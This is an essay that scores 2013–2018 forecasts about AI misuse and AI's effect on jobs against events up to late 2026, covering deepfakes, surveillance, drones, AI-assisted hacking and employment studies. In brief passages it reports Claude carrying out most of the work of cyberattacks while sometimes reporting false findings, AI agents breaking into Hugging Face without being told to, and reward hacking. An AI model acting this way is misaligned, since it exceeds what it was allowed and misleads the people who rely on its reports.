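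All four feared uses have since happened, but mostly with later models. By May 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified 49 sites made up largely of AI-written articles, and two years later it had identified more than 1,200. Many seem to exist to earn advertising money rather than to mislead voters. OpenAI correctly predicted how people would misuse fluent text generators, but it thought a model was good enough for those uses about four years too early.

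### The 2024 elections

Brundage and colleagues warned of realistic videos of leaders making inflammatory remarks and of personalised messages to voters in swing districts. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Zelensky told his soldiers to surrender. The video was unconvincing, and he denied it within hours. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, people shared a fake recording in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote.

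More than 60 countries voted in 2024, and many people expected a large number of such fakes. In January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But studies found less than people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 pieces of AI-made disinformation that spread widely during Britain's election and 11 during the French and European elections, and found no sign that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections.

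Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their own speeches. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive deepfakes cheaply without AI, for instance by mislabelling an old video.

It isn't clear which way the reporting is biased. Journalists were looking hard for deepfakes in 2024, so they probably caught a larger share of the prominent ones than anyone catches of private sexual fakes. But fact-checkers can label only what they recognise as AI, and Meta had an interest in a low figure. Finding no effect on election results also doesn't rule one out, because a small shift in votes would be hard to detect.

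Experiments suggest that AI persuasion could still become a serious problem, though perhaps not in the way Brundage and colleagues described. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The models changed people's opinions, mostly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which busy voters may not do.

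Another 2018 warning was that people would deny genuine evidence. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup a week after the ailing president appeared in a video that opponents had called a deepfake. Later analyses found no sign that anyone had faked it. Doubt about real videos was therefore causing political harm three years before the Zelensky fake.

### State surveillance

The story of the man with the smoke bombs was already coming true eight months before the 2018 report. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese documents about a policing system in Xinjiang that combined data from checkpoints, phones and other sources to flag people as suspicious. In one week of June 2017, it flagged about 24,000 people in the south of the region, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps for what they called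 "education and training".

Brundage and colleagues deserve credit for explaining why such surveillance would spread. They wrote that many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens but found it too expensive to use. They expected AI to pick out the important video clips and the likely leaders of a movement. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that Moscow's facial recognition cameras had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters, some before they reached a protest.

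Surveillance may be the misuse of AI that affects the most people, and it is among the worst documented. Outsiders know about surveillance in Xinjiang largely from leaks, satellite images and people who got out. A broader count by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, but that figure includes lawful policing in democracies.

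### Autonomous weapons

In July 2015 AI researchers called in an open letter for a ban on weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention". The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of armed quadcopters that hunt for people of a certain description, and excludes drones for which a person makes every targeting decision. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports that 3,037 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter by January 2016.

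The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Israel's Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives into them, had existed since the 1990s, so the claim only makes sense as a forecast about weapons that pick out people or vehicles. On that reading it was probably right. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had, the year before, used Turkish drones that could attack without a link to an operator. The experts didn't establish that any drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone.

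The letter also forecast that autonomous weapons would become cheap and ubiquitous, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Small drones have become cheap and ubiquitous in Ukraine, where by most estimates they now cause the majority of casualties, but people steer most of them. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones it obtained that year. With most of the AI-guided drones, a person still picks the target, and software takes over for the final approach in case jamming cuts the radio link. This fits the 2018 scenario of attacks beyond radio contact, but it doesn't meet the letter's definition of autonomous weapons. It is also debatable whether a country defending itself this way is misusing AI.

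AI has influenced the choice of targets in a way that neither document emphasised. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the tool as a database. If the account is accurate, officers formally made each decision but exercised little judgement of their own.

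The signatories thought it "only a matter of time" before terrorists had autonomous weapons, but no clear case is public. Brundage and colleagues had the same worry and expected a growing gap between attack and defence, since drones are cheap and nobody can protect every public place. Terrorists have kept using drones with human pilots, as Islamic State was doing before 2018. The scenario of the robot assassin in the ministry was also too early, because robots improved slowly and none on sale by 2023 could have passed for a general-purpose office cleaner.

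War reporting can overstate or understate the autonomy of weapons, because manufacturers exaggerate it to sell their products and armies keep their real systems secret.

### Hacking

Digital security had the most scenarios in the 2018 report, and Brundage and colleagues expected attackers and defenders to take up AI early. At the time they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for programs that attacked and defended computers without human help, but the winner did poorly against human experts.

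*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a poll at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. No well-documented case appeared in that time, though attackers may have used AI unnoticed. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used language models for modest help with research, code and phishing.

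The first known attacks in which AI did most of the work came in 2025. In August Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations. Claude was also used to analyse the victims' finances and suggest how much ransom to demand, which closely matches a 2018 scenario about estimating people's "willingness to pay". In November Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, although it sometimes reported false findings.

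The sharpest increase came in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents, and one such tool was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The NCSC didn't publish a count. In Japan, Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these are thought to involve AI, but nobody has established how many. (The agents that broke into Hugging Face don't count here, because nobody had told them to.)

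The NCSC's findings closely match the argument about cost. AI tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and are cheap to run in large numbers. But none of the weaknesses they exploit is new, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. There is little sign yet of the new kinds of attack that Brundage and colleagues also expected. The tools are also easy to detect. The forecast that attacks would be harder to trace could still be right, because detecting an attack doesn't reveal who launched it. But the record is biased, because investigators will find the easily detected attacks first and may miss any that are harder to detect.

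Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's annual review had been less alarming about one part of the problem. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, with over a thousand patches to the Linux kernel in a month, but experts hadn't seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited those flaws. Both findings can be true if attackers were mostly using AI on old weaknesses that organisations had never fixed.

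One of the 2018 stories anticipated something like this. In it, big companies use AI to find flaws in their own systems. A year or two later, criminals use the same methods to attack older devices that nobody has updated. The tools in the NCSC's account also began as software for authorised testing. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack, though one of its technology chiefs thinks attackers will benefit more in the short term. It is too early to score the NCSC's forecast that criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

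Brundage and colleagues were two or more years too early in their timing, but they may prove right about the importance of hacking, since it is the fastest-growing category of misuse at the end of 2026.

### The missing biology

None of the 19 scenarios involves biological weapons, although one participant in the workshop behind the report came from an organisation concerned with biological risk. Brundage and colleagues brought up biology mainly to suggest that AI researchers could learn from the field's long experience of handling dangerous research. By the end of 2023, leading AI companies were treating help with biological weapons as one of the most serious risks of their models.

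Whether this was a bad omission depends on how much AI helps, and the best test so far found little benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted real laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

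So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Across the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it offers little evidence about how much the models of December 2026 could help, or about people who already have training.

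There is no publicly known case of a biological attack carried out with significant help from AI. For an event this rare, eight years without an attack would be likely even if the risk had risen considerably, so the lack of one doesn't show that Brundage and colleagues were right to leave it out.

### Whether the warnings prevented anything

If people read a warning that criminals will exploit a weakness, and fix the weakness in response, the harm never comes and the warning looks wrong. Brundage and colleagues could fairly say this about any of their scenarios that hasn't happened, since they wrote about a world without adequate defences. Where such defences arrived, the forecast's condition wasn't met, so the forecast is neither right nor wrong.

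The reply needs evidence, though, because otherwise no warning could ever be scored as wrong. The evidence should show that somebody put up a defence, preferably because of the warning, and that the harm was smaller where the defence existed than where it didn't.

GPT-2 provided something close to a natural experiment on whether withholding a model prevents misuse. While OpenAI was holding back the full model, several researchers reproduced it in whole or in part, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two recent graduates of Brown University put a full-sized copy online in August 2019, about ten weeks before OpenAI released its own. If the staged release had been preventing a wave of fake news, some of it should have appeared once the copy was available, but as far as anyone could see, none did. Ten weeks is short and the copy was somewhat obscure, but the more likely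 explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't yet very useful to propagandists.

There is some direct evidence of prevention in the 2024 elections. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the American vote. Many of those users were probably joking, and anyone determined could have used a free image generator with no such rule. The refusals may have reduced the number of casual fakes, but they can't explain why serious propagandists, who had other tools, achieved so little.

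Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required American platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request. If repeated surveys find that fewer people are affected after that date, and that the fall is larger in the United States than in countries without such a law, the law probably helped. Counts of removed images can't show whether it helped, because they would rise if platforms enforced the rule better or if people made more fakes.

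The defences against hacking that Brundage and colleagues proposed have been only partly effective. One was to let customers use powerful models through a central service without getting a copy, so that the provider could watch for abuse. Most leading companies now work this way, and it is how Anthropic caught the attacks of 2025. But the attackers the NCSC describes avoid much of that scrutiny by using cheap open models or getting access from illegal resellers. Brundage and colleagues had expected this, writing that limits on the spread of code alone were "unlikely to succeed fully".

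The 2015 letter is the least likely to have prevented anything. Its signatories asked for a ban, and governments hadn't adopted one by December 2026. If terrorists still lack autonomous weapons, that is probably because drones with human pilots are easier to get and work well enough for their purposes.

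## Scoring forecasts about jobs

Most people who use AI at work aren't misusing it, but ordinary use can still put somebody out of a job. The best-known estimate, from 2013, was that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. People still cite it, not quite accurately, as a prediction that nearly half of all work would disappear.

Forecasts about jobs tend to run together three claims: that AI can do certain tasks, that employers use it for them, and that fewer people have jobs as a result. Any of these can be true without the next. A simple equation shows why:

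workers needed = amount of work wanted × hours per unit of work ÷ hours each person works

If AI halves the time it takes to translate a page, and customers respond to the lower price by ordering twice as many pages, the number of translators stays the same. If customers order no more pages than before, half the translators have to find other work.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

In *The future of employment*, Frey and Osborne (2017) asked which American occupations computers and robots could take over. The two Oxford researchers circulated the study in 2013, before its journal publication, so the forecast is older than AlphaGo.

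Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked the 70 of 702 occupations they felt surest about. They labelled an occupation 1 if a machine could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. The 37 occupations labelled 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, while nurses, lawyers and waiters were labelled 0.

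To extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne assumed that three things would hold machines back: handling objects in untidy surroundings, creativity, and social skill. They chose nine O\*NET ratings that measure these, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical program called a classifier then learned from the 70 examples how the ratings went with the labels. It gave every occupation a score, f, and converted the score into a probability:

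p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. Dishwashers received 77% and public relations specialists 18%.

The people who trained the classifier had labelled waiters as safe, but it gave waiters a 94% risk. For six of the 70 occupations, its estimate fell on the opposite side of 50% from the label. Frey and Osborne considered it an advantage that the classifier's estimates could differ from their labels, since some of the labels were probably mistakes.

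Finally, they added up the jobs in every occupation with a risk above 70%. These made up 47% of US employment and included most jobs in transport, office support and factories, as well as many in shops and restaurants. The high-risk jobs were mostly badly paid and seldom needed a degree.

Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the rest. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the one labelled 1 higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels fitted the nine ratings, but not that the labels were right, because the classifier would have learned any mistake the experts made, such as mislabelling accountants.

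The 47% figure is a claim about tasks. The 2013 text of *The Future of Employment* puts the automation "perhaps a decade or two" away and adds, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." It lists reasons the number might be lower, including cheap labour, regulation and workers moving to other tasks. Readers mostly ignored these caveats. Even an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats the figure as a forecast that total employment would fall by 47% in 20 years.

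### Rival measures of exposure

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. This was much lower than Frey and Osborne's estimate. They argued that people with the same job title do different things, so they used a survey of what individual workers did. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% risk, for example, but about three-quarters of those clerks did some teamwork or had face-to-face contact.

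A later OECD estimate was 14% on average and 10% for the United States. The US figure fell from 47% mainly because the OECD's researchers described jobs in more detail, so the drop is not a clear refutation of the earlier estimate. They still relied on Frey and Osborne's judgements of what machines could do, including their beliefs about creativity and social skill.

In 2017, Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell asked what makes a task suitable for machine learning. Their criteria included a clear link between inputs and outputs, plenty of examples to learn from, and no need for dexterity or long chains of reasoning. The next year, with Daniel Rock, they had people rate work activities against such criteria and used the ratings to score 964 occupations. Nearly every occupation contained some suitable tasks but hardly any consisted entirely of them, so they expected AI to reorganize jobs more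 often than it eliminated them.

In a paper first circulated in 2019, Michael Webb used patents to judge what AI could do. His program extracted verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents, such as "diagnose" with "disease", and counted how often similar pairs appeared in O\*NET's task descriptions. He counted an occupation as exposed if many patents described its tasks. When he applied the same method to older patents for robots and software, it identified occupations that later lost jobs and pay, a stronger test than the other measures had passed.

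Webb found that highly skilled workers were the most exposed. They included chemical engineers, whom Frey and Osborne had given a 2% risk, and optometrists, whom they had given 14%. The other measures differed just as sharply. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues ranked concierges highest and massage therapists lowest, while Frey and Osborne had given concierges a 21% risk and massage therapists 54%.

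So by 2019 economists did not agree on which workers were at risk. Webb's and Brynjolfsson's forecasts about office work have proved more accurate, though Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's rule about long chains of reasoning failed once models could work through a problem at length. Webb also had six more years of patents to work from.

### Truck drivers, surgeons and radiologists

The researchers surveyed in 2016 also forecast when AI could do particular jobs. Grace and colleagues reported even odds for truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031 and surgery by 2053. These forecasts were about when someone could build a machine that did the job better and more cheaply than people, not when employers would buy it.

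None of these dates has arrived, and nobody has fully automated any of the three jobs, so neither the dates nor their order can be scored yet. Truck driving is the closest, since a few driverless trucks have carried freight in Texas since 2025. For retail, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected AI to be able to do the job in 10 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected 20.

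The respondents were most confident that their own profession was safe. Their median forecasts for automating AI research ranged from 80 years among Europeans to 124 among North Americans. Ten years later, AI was routinely proving publishable theorems. Researchers do more than prove theorems, but 80 years looks very slow. The survey's 32 tasks also included some office work, and the respondents expected AI to manage translation and telephone banking a few years before truck driving.

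Geoffrey Hinton made the period's most famous forecast about a single occupation. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

Both deadlines have passed. AI can now match radiologists at spotting many conditions, and hospitals widely use it to move urgent scans up the queue or take measurements. It is less clear whether AI reads the full range of scans better than a radiologist, because most tests cover one condition at a time. The implied forecast about jobs was wrong. In May 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered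 a record number of training places in 2025 and still had trouble filling vacancies.

Radiologists also talk to other doctors, plan examinations and carry out procedures. Suppose reading scans takes 40% of their time and AI halves the reading time. Each scan then needs 20% less of a radiologist's time, and a 25% rise in the number of scans would keep them all busy. Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast about tasks, but he had attached the forecast to career advice. If students had followed that advice, hospitals would be even shorter of radiologists.

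### What happened to the high-risk occupations

If Frey and Osborne's scores applied to jobs as well as tasks, the occupations they rated riskiest should have grown more slowly than the rest. ITIF's *Oops the predicted 47 percent of job loss from AI didn't happen* (2022) checked this for 2013 to 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, rated at 99% risk, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, rated the safest of the 702 occupations, fell by 8.9%. Overall, higher risk was associated with weaker employment growth, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation between occupations.

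ITIF is a think tank that generally favours new technology, and the title of its analysis treats the 47% as a forecast of job losses. Its figures still suggest that the scores were little help to someone choosing a career. Economists had long observed that computers replace people mainly in routine work, and this older rule did better from 2013 to 2018. Once one knows how routine an occupation is, the 2013 scores add nothing to a forecast of its employment.

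ITIF also complained that the list of threatened occupations included some with little chance of automation, and gave fashion models, barbers and school bus drivers as examples. The first example now looks weaker, because in 2025 the clothing company Guess ran an advertisement in *Vogue* with a model that AI had generated. The other two still look sensible.

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) found a stronger pattern using the organisation's own, later risk estimates. It compared 38 broad occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by 6% on average in the riskier half and 18% in the safer half. The few occupations that shrank, including clerical support and metalworking, had all been at high risk. However, food preparation assistants, the riskiest group, grew faster than every other occupation except computing professionals.

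Countries with more jobs at high risk of automation did not have weaker employment growth. The OECD found that the recovery from the financial crisis in the years after 2012 didn't explain this result. It suggests that automation may have made goods cheaper, raising demand for them and creating jobs elsewhere.

The article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics followed 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples. Ten of these, including truck drivers and cleaners, seemed to be threatened only by the new AI and robots. Employment in those ten grew by 13.9% between 2008 and 2018, about twice as fast as employment in general. Employment in the other 17, which older kinds of computing had already affected, grew by 2.7%. Half of that decade came before the 2013 forecast, so this is a test of whether the AI boom had begun to destroy jobs, not a clean test of the scores.

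Plausible reasoning about a job's tasks can mislead, as it did for paralegals. Frey and Osborne put the probability of computerisation at 94% for paralegals and 3.5% for lawyers, because software was already searching legal documents. From 2008 to 2018, the number of paralegals grew by 13.7%, faster than the number of lawyers.

### Six occupations compared

The table compares the 2013 scores with a 2025 measure based on chatbot use. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft, sorted 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot by the work activities involved. An occupation gets a high "applicability" score if people often use Copilot for its activities and Copilot does them well. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) pair the same two measures in *Rethinking Automation Risk*. The employment figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

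| Occupation | Risk, 2013 | AI applicability, 2025 (0 to 1) | Change in US jobs, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 0.40 | −50.9% |
| Forklift and similar drivers | 93% | Near 0 | +0.8% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 69% | Near 0 | −0.3% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | 0.44 | +32.0% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 0.49 | +49.4% |
| Reporters | 11% | 0.39 | −28.3% |

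In ten of the 15 pairs of occupations, the one given the higher risk in 2013 did worse on employment, so the rank correlation is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. Without telemarketers, five pairs match the forecast and five don't, and the correlation falls to 0. Telemarketing had already lost 37% of its jobs between 1999 and 2009, so anyone who extended that trend would also have predicted its decline.

The two risk measures are negatively correlated across the six occupations. The occupation with the higher risk in 2013 also has the higher applicability score in five pairs and the lower one in nine. Forklift drivers and cleaners are tied near 0, so that pair is excluded, and the rank correlation is (5 − 9)/14, or −0.29. Six other occupations could give a different figure, but Singulariki's *The 2013 reversal*, a personal website that plots every American occupation, also finds that work once rated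 safest is now the most exposed.

The last two columns don't show cause and effect. Translators had the highest applicability score and the fastest growth, but that growth came before language models could translate well. Reporters lost jobs mainly because newspapers lost advertising.

### The order that Altman thought had reversed

In April 2022, when OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL-E 2, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier had been that AI would affect physical work first, then mental work, and perhaps one day creative work. He added, "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order."

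This has held up well as a statement about tasks. AI was producing usable illustrations in 2022 and good essays in 2023, agents began doing general office work on a computer later, and robots still can't clean an ordinary house. Some evidence from jobs supports it too. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, a website where freelancers find work, and found that writers there got about 2% fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT's release and earned about 5% less. Designers lost work after image generators arrived. Freelancers are a sensitive indicator because clients can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone.

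Altman's summary of the old view fits Frey and Osborne's forecast only loosely. They expected the first wave of automation to take over clerical work, driving and factory work. Progress would then slow while engineers struggled with dexterity, before a second wave reached creative and social work. They were right that progress on dexterity would be slow, and wrote in 2013 that the problem was unlikely to be fully solved within "the next decade or two".

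Frey and Osborne wrongly thought the main obstacle to machine creativity was "stating our creative values sufficiently clearly" to put them into a program. Language models and image generators didn't need anyone to state those values, because they learned from an enormous number of things that people had already written or drawn. Frey and Osborne made a similar argument about social skill, where they thought the obstacle was common sense that people find hard to put into words. Their evidence was that chatbots kept failing the Loebner Prize's version of the Turing test, the standard that GPT-4.5 met in 2025.

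*The Future of Employment* suggested that big databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs to order, which is roughly what happened. Yet its classifier gave application developers only a 4% risk of automation, because the job scores highly for originality.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

Studies that end in 2019 or 2021 are too early to show much about the effect of language models. The most discussed evidence since then is about people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for millions of American workers, to compare employment in the occupations most and least exposed to AI before and after late 2022. They compared occupations within each company, so that companies shrinking overall wouldn't distort the result.

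Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The number of software developers in that age group fell by nearly 20% from its peak. Employment did not fall similarly among older workers in the same occupations. The losses were mainly in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to learn or to check their work.

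Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini studied 285,000 American companies the same year and found something similar. They counted a company as adopting AI if it had advertised jobs for people to install it. Junior employment at these companies fell by nearly 8% within a year and a half, relative to other companies, while senior employment kept growing. The companies had mostly stopped hiring juniors rather than dismissed them.

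The timing allows another explanation. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic cut back just as ChatGPT appeared. A comparison within companies doesn't rule this out, since a company short of money may cut junior programmers first. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues got similar results when they left out technology companies, which makes the alternative less likely but doesn't exclude it. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that AI is not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment.

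Other studies found almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but the records showed no change in pay or hours. The study was precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of the internet.

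These results conflict less than they appear to. If people under 26 hold 7% of the jobs in an exposed occupation and their employment falls by 13%, total employment in the occupation falls by only 0.9%, which a study of all workers could easily miss. Denmark may also differ from the United States. The Danish study followed people who already had jobs, so it would not have included graduates who never got one.

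The effect could also show up in pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do and compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023. They estimate that this cost 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year, or roughly $4,800 each. The effect was largest among the lowest paid, and they found none among top earners. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment company. Their finding needs confirmation, particularly because other evidence suggests chatbots are used most in better-paid office work.

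### Jobs and hiring in late 2026

By 2026 AI was in common use at work, but employers had cut fewer jobs than they expected. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 53% of American employees used AI at least a few times a year and 32% used it often. It also cites two surveys by the consultancy McKinsey, the second of which can be used to score a forecast in the first. In the earlier survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

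Workers also report few job losses. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that summer, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said AI had helped them get promoted. Three per cent of the American workforce would still be about five million people. These figures are rough, because workers may not know why they were dismissed and the survey cannot count jobs that employers never advertised.

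Those unadvertised jobs are the subject of a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment and found 1.5 million fewer jobs than it predicts, a gap of about 4.5% (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that "the missing workers aren't being laid off"; employers never hired them.

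The size of the gap depends on the trend it is measured against, and nobody knows how many office workers the economy would have needed in 2026 without AI. The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Their figures on junior jobs are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed.

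The latest monthly figures don't show a collapse. In October 2026 the share of American jobs that were vacant rose to 4.6%, the highest since May 2024. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services, two fields that look vulnerable to AI, led the rise. Hiring stayed flat, however, so some of these vacancies may never turn into jobs. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put unemployment at 4.0%, which is low by historical standards, but the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, such as graduates who have gone back to university.

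So far, the evidence for lost jobs is strongest for young people in exposed office occupations, many of which Frey and Osborne expected to be safe. Their list may still prove more accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that between 2024 and 2034 employment will fall by 3.9% in office support, 2.0% in sales and 1.1% in factory production, and Frey and Osborne put most of this work in their high-risk group. McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that more than 70% of the employment in declining occupations will be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs. These are also forecasts, and the projected losses in office support and sales total about a million jobs over ten years, in a country with more than 160 million.

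## Which kinds of reasoning produced the hits and the misses

A forecast can come true for reasons unrelated to the argument behind it. Frey and Osborne were right about telemarketers, for example, but those jobs were already disappearing, so their method probably deserves little credit. Anyone deciding which methods to trust next time has to check an argument's steps as well as its conclusion.

### Checking the steps

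One way to check a forecaster's reasoning is to see whether the event came about as the forecaster described. OpenAI's founders correctly predicted general computer agents but were wrong about how to build them.

Identifying which step of a forecast failed also helps. Hinton was largely right that neural networks would learn to read scans, but wrong that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists. His forecast is therefore some evidence for extrapolating from progress in image recognition, and evidence against predicting job losses from the tasks AI can do.

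If an argument contains numbers, a scorer can replace a wrong number with the right one and recalculate the conclusion. If the new conclusion is much more accurate, the method was better than the original result. Few forecasts from 2014–2018 were explicit enough for this, but a well-known one from 2020 was.

A lesson drawn from one set of forecasts will naturally fit that set, so the hardest check is to try it on later ones.

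Some of the arguments were about timing, some about the order of events, and some about what kind of thing would happen. Warnings about reward hacking were of the last type, so it makes little sense to mark them down for having no date.

### Seven arguments

Many forecasters combined several arguments, so this table goes by the main one.

| Argument | Best hit | Worst miss | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
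| Computing power is growing fast, so abilities will too | Systems far beyond those of 2018 | The rate of growth | Timing |
| An impressive demonstration will soon lead to the finished thing | OpenAI's Dota program, a month late | Driverless cars by 2021 | Timing |
| What is hard for people is hard for machines | No AI bestseller yet | Laundry before publishable theorems | Order |
| One ability requires all the others | Predicting text taught models much more than grammar | Adult-level language only alongside human-level AI | Order |
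| People will do whatever becomes cheap and profitable | Tailored scams and mass surveillance | A decisive wave of election deepfakes | Kind |
| Any strong optimiser exploits a flawed measure | Reward hacking, from the boat race to Hugging Face | Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in Vaid's tests | Kind |
| Experts have a feel for dates | The school essay in 2023 | Publishable theorems in 50 years | Timing |

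Demonstrations misled people mostly about reliability. A perfect ride around Palo Alto showed that a car could drive itself once, on a route its makers knew. Sutskever's Dota promise came close because the goal was a demonstration. OpenAI's program only had to win some matches, and its losses would not injure anyone.

How hard people find a task predicts how hard it will be for machines only if the reasons are the same. Moravec's paradox reverses this rule, which improved forecasts about robots but not about mental tasks. Neither version accounts for how many examples a machine can learn from or whether a computer can check its answers.

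Bostrom and Hutter drew opposite conclusions from the claim that language requires every other ability. Bostrom inferred that full language understanding would come near the end of AI development, while Hutter inferred that predicting text was a good way to work towards general intelligence. Their shared premise has held up fairly well, but Bostrom's conclusion also depended on the other abilities being nearly complete before language became useful. Language models instead learned rough versions of many abilities together.

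Forecasts based on falling costs did well where cost had been the obstacle, as it was for fraudsters who wanted to write tailored messages and police states that wanted to watch everyone. They did less well on political propaganda, because propagandists already had cheap fakes and struggled instead to change voters' minds. This reasoning is also weaker on jobs, where lower prices can raise demand, and it helps little in predicting timing unless the forecaster knows when the price will fall.

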